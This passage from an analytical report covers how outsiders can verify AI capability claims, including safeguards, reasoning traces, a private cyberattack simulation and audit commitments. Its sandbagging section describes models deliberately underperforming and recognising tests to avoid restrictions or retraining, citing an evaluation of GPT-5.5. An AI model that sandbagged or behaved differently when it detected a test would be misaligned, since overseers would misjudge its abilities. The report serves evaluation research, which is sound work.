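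Safeguards may also stop the model from attempting the tasks. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced Astra's broad release, it said the model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability and that only trusted testers would have its most powerful cybersecurity abilities at first. AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards off. An ordinary customer who ran similar tests on the public version would have measured the safeguards as well as the model, so a low score wouldn't have contradicted AISI's result.

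When a model refuses some tasks in a test, evaluators can only give a range for what it would have scored without refusals. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 25 and refuses 15. Without refusals, it would have scored between 60% and 75%. Leaving out the refused tasks gives 71%, but that assumes they were as hard as the others. Filters may block the hardest or most dangerous tasks more often. OpenAI advises evaluators to report how many samples were affected by refusals, which lets readers work out the range.

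Many outsiders can't read the model's reasoning, which may reveal that it guessed, looked up an answer or noticed it was being tested. OpenAI provides records of this reasoning, called reasoning traces, where evaluators need them to assess deception, deliberate underperformance or awareness of being tested. METR and Apollo, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, have used this access since GPT-5. OpenAI decides who gets it, so an independent critic with a good test may still see only the model's answers.

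A developer can also change a model without changing its name, so someone who knows only the name can't tell which version's success rate to expect. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version with the same name completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it is weak evidence that the newer version was better. But the newer version also completed another simulation, which no earlier model had passed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

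Once a developer withdraws a version of a model, outsiders can no longer reproduce its scores. They can only re-analyse its answers, if the evaluator saved and published them. Some versions were never available to ordinary testers, such as the o3 that OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

Confidentiality terms can make a claim harder to verify even when an evaluator has good access. ARC Prize signs confidentiality agreements with some developers, partly to protect its hidden tasks. But similar terms could also stop an evaluator from disclosing the version, safeguards or budget behind a score. Readers need those details to interpret the score, so it is much less useful if the evaluator can't publish them.

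### When the model recognises a test

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. A model might do this if it predicted that a high score would lead to restrictions or retraining. The developer and everyone else who tested the model would then underestimate it.

Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately giving wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. The test gave the model context indicating that high scores might block its release or lead to unlearning, which is training that removes an ability.

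OpenAI's guide for outside evaluators reports that GPT-5.5 scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on another sandbagging task, with no meaningful underperformance. But when Apollo read the reasoning traces, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples that included a threat, compared with 0% of the samples used for comparison.

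The most worrying explanation is that the model did well because it recognised a test of its honesty, and would sandbag otherwise. The scores give some evidence against this. If the 52% applies equally to each task, then 48% of the samples on each task showed no clear sign of awareness. Even if all the errors on the third task occurred in those samples, the model still got about 99.2% of them right, so its good performance wasn't limited to cases where it visibly recognised the test.

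This argument depends on the traces, and a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so the true share may be higher than 52%. The contrast with 0% also suggests that the threat itself made the test recognisable. Apollo had to tell the model about the consequences of a high score to give it a motive for sandbagging, and few real users would mention such consequences.

Apollo also needed to know how well the model performed when it had no reason to hide its abilities. A drop from 99% to 70% under threat would be easy to see on questions that a model normally answers correctly. But nobody has a normal score for comparison when testing whether a new model can do something that no earlier model could.

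Private test sets keep a model from scoring too high by remembering answers, but they don't prevent sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Even if a model has never seen the questions, it can recognise a test from the style of the instructions or the setting and give wrong answers. Replication may not help either. If five teams use recognisable tests and the model sandbags on all of them, the five scores will agree and all be too low.

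Deliberate underperformance mostly undermines claims that a model can't do something. A model that gets 80% of new, well-made tasks right can do those tasks, even if it might have failed some of the others on purpose. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is much weaker evidence that the model lacks them. To trust that score, an evaluator would want reasoning traces, tasks that look like ordinary work, and a comparison with the model's score after training on similar tasks. If a little of this training raised the score a lot, the model probably already had much of the ability. Outsiders usually need the developer's help to get the reasoning traces and to train the model.

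### Findings too dangerous to publish

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. The companies said that the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

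Both companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had informed the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The statement does not name the models or the algorithms.

The statement leaves out almost everything a reader would need to judge how capable the models are. It gives no success rate, budget or number of failed attempts. According to the statement, "researchers" found the weaknesses while testing the models, so it is unclear how much of the work the models did. The two companies' findings also may not concern the same weakness. If different models had independently found the same one, that would be good evidence that current systems can do such work repeatedly.

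Anthropic had earlier published findings that outsiders could check. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes a significant weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and an improved attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected any system in use at the time.

Some cryptographic results are easy to verify. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack on HAWK runs within hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can check whether it works. The AES result is a subtler improvement in speed. A Lean proof can help verify it if experts have checked the proof's formal statement.

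The December findings are harder to verify because the checks that would convince outsiders would also reveal information the company wants to keep secret. If the company had a practical attack, it could solve fresh challenges set by outsiders without showing its method, but the challenges would reveal which algorithm was weak. If the finding was a theoretical improvement, there might be nothing to demonstrate, and someone would have to read the proof.

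Secrecy also biases the public record. Anthropic could publish the July findings partly because they endangered nobody, but it withheld its findings about cryptography that is in use. Anyone who judges AI's ability in this field only from published results will probably underestimate it.

### What a briefed agency can confirm

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery two days before the companies' statement. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He said it concerned algorithms currently in use. He wouldn't name them or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the US National Security Agency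 (NSA).

This is better evidence than the companies' word alone. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when they released new models in September, and impressive discoveries may attract investors. The NCSC has no such interest, and it would lose credibility if the discovery turned out to be false.

Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The agency's confirmation is close to an independent check if British cryptographers then worked through the mathematics themselves. It adds almost nothing if the agency accepted the American conclusion, because any mistake in that conclusion would affect both statements. It is unclear from Whitehouse's published remarks which happened.

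Even a thorough check would confirm only part of the claim, because a mathematician can establish that a weakness is real without knowing whether a person or a model found it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies said on 2 December that AI companies had told them about new findings that affect some of the cryptography in use today. Readers have only the companies' account of the part that the unreleased models played.

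Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they take the weaknesses seriously. The NSA has also told the operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch sooner, but the NCSC has kept its 2030 deadline for the most important British systems. All four say there is no immediate threat. Their responses could reflect a weakness that is real but not yet practical to exploit, or caution about a discovery whose consequences nobody fully understands.

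Few independent experts can help check the claim. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian writes that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. If they spoke out, they could lose access to information about a major event in their field. He adds that many cryptographers distrust the NSA, although it has been the most useful source of technical information. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published one statement that names no algorithms.

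Outsiders had to guess, and several separate stories became mixed up. On 30 November, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on some of the newer, post-quantum standards, but independent cryptographers called the attack impractical. There were also rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a famous problem with large implications for encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply.

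Outside experts could check such a finding in confidence. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) consists of 21 cryptographers, mostly from universities, who review advances in code-breaking and advise on how to disclose them. Its website lists a first statement as forthcoming.

To give useful confirmation, members of a panel like this would need to see the actual work and be free to say what they had checked. They could then answer questions that Whitehouse didn't, such as how much humans contributed and whether the models had failed on many other algorithms, without naming the algorithm at risk. They would also have to be free to report a negative verdict. A panel that can publish only with the company's consent has the same weakness as an evaluator under contract.

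Until such a review appears, the confirmation is strong evidence that somebody found a real weakness, but weaker evidence of what the models contributed. It doesn't show how often they succeed at this kind of work.

### A private test that states its conditions

AISI's report on its hardest cyberattack simulation shows how much an evaluator can disclose about a test that others can't run. The simulation, Zero Energy, is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. The builders deliberately planted no way to break in. The models were given only an objective, essentially to take control of the research part of the network, and had to work without human help.

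| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Excluding that run makes little difference, because counting it as a failure would still leave a success rate of 92%.

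The Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is 76% to 100%, but it applies only to repeated attempts on this one network. Twelve runs against one network are much weaker evidence about companies in general than one run against each of twelve networks would be.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, states in its abstract that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't describe the public versions. Zorz lists further conditions from the report:

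- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack.
- AISI had switched off one of the standard protections in Windows because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The systems had security updates only from before September 2026.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
- A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

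Most of these conditions probably made the task easier than attacking a well-defended company. But AISI notes that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results. The success rate is therefore a lower bound on what these models can do to this network, but it could be higher or lower than their success rate against real organisations.

The configuration error weakens the claim that the models can break into a network like this from outside. It weakens the comparison between models less, since Sol took the same test and never succeeded. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the error if AISI had not disclosed it, and they would have had no reason to treat the two claims differently.

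News coverage was less careful about conditions. The headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a time less than a third of the median, presumably from one of the fastest runs.

Outsiders can't check the result in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), because the network is private and few people have access to the models without safeguards. AISI expects to test other companies' models in future. Those tests would show how OpenAI's models compare with their rivals, but an independent check would need another team, preferably with its own network. Readers still have good reason to trust this result more than an unexplained score, because AISI gave several reasons not to conclude too much from it.

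### What the American and European commitments secure

AISI's access depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and most outside testers likewise depend on the developer's. Recent commitments in the United States and the European Union could, in different ways, make access more dependable.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to set up internal safety teams. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

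An auditor of internal controls checks whether a company follows its own procedures, which can be done without testing a model. The hiring deadline doesn't by itself give the auditor access to an unreleased model or a version without safeguards, or the right to publish a critical report. Unless the January standards require these things, they will depend on each company's contract with the auditor it pays.

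Unlike outside testers, an auditor with access to a company's records could count how many versions the company had tested, compare the published scores with the unpublished ones, and see whether anyone had changed the test harness after a bad result. Readers could then adjust a headline score for selective reporting. The standards would need to require the number of versions tested, and the company would have to let the auditor publish it.

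The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific about testing the models themselves. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to do their own tests and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that may pose what the Act calls systemic risks, such as helping to build weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

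A signatory can skip the external evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

The code addresses several of the limits on outsiders by calling for evaluators to have enough time, computing and access to the model. Access can include the model's reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. At 42.6 hours per run, that would allow about 15 rounds of running a test and improving the harness, compared with three in a week.

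After release, signatories also agree to give some independent evaluators free access for research on these risks. They promise not to train on the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators who test and publish responsibly. An evaluator can't easily verify the promise about training, and the same is true of zero data retention. Secure enclaves could protect the tasks better.

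Much depends on how companies interpret words such as "adequate" and "qualified". The code also binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Its requirements concern systemic risks, so an outside evaluator testing for cyberattacks may get access to a model without safeguards. But they don't require a company to let anyone check a claim that the same model has set a record in mathematics or writes better code than a competitor's.
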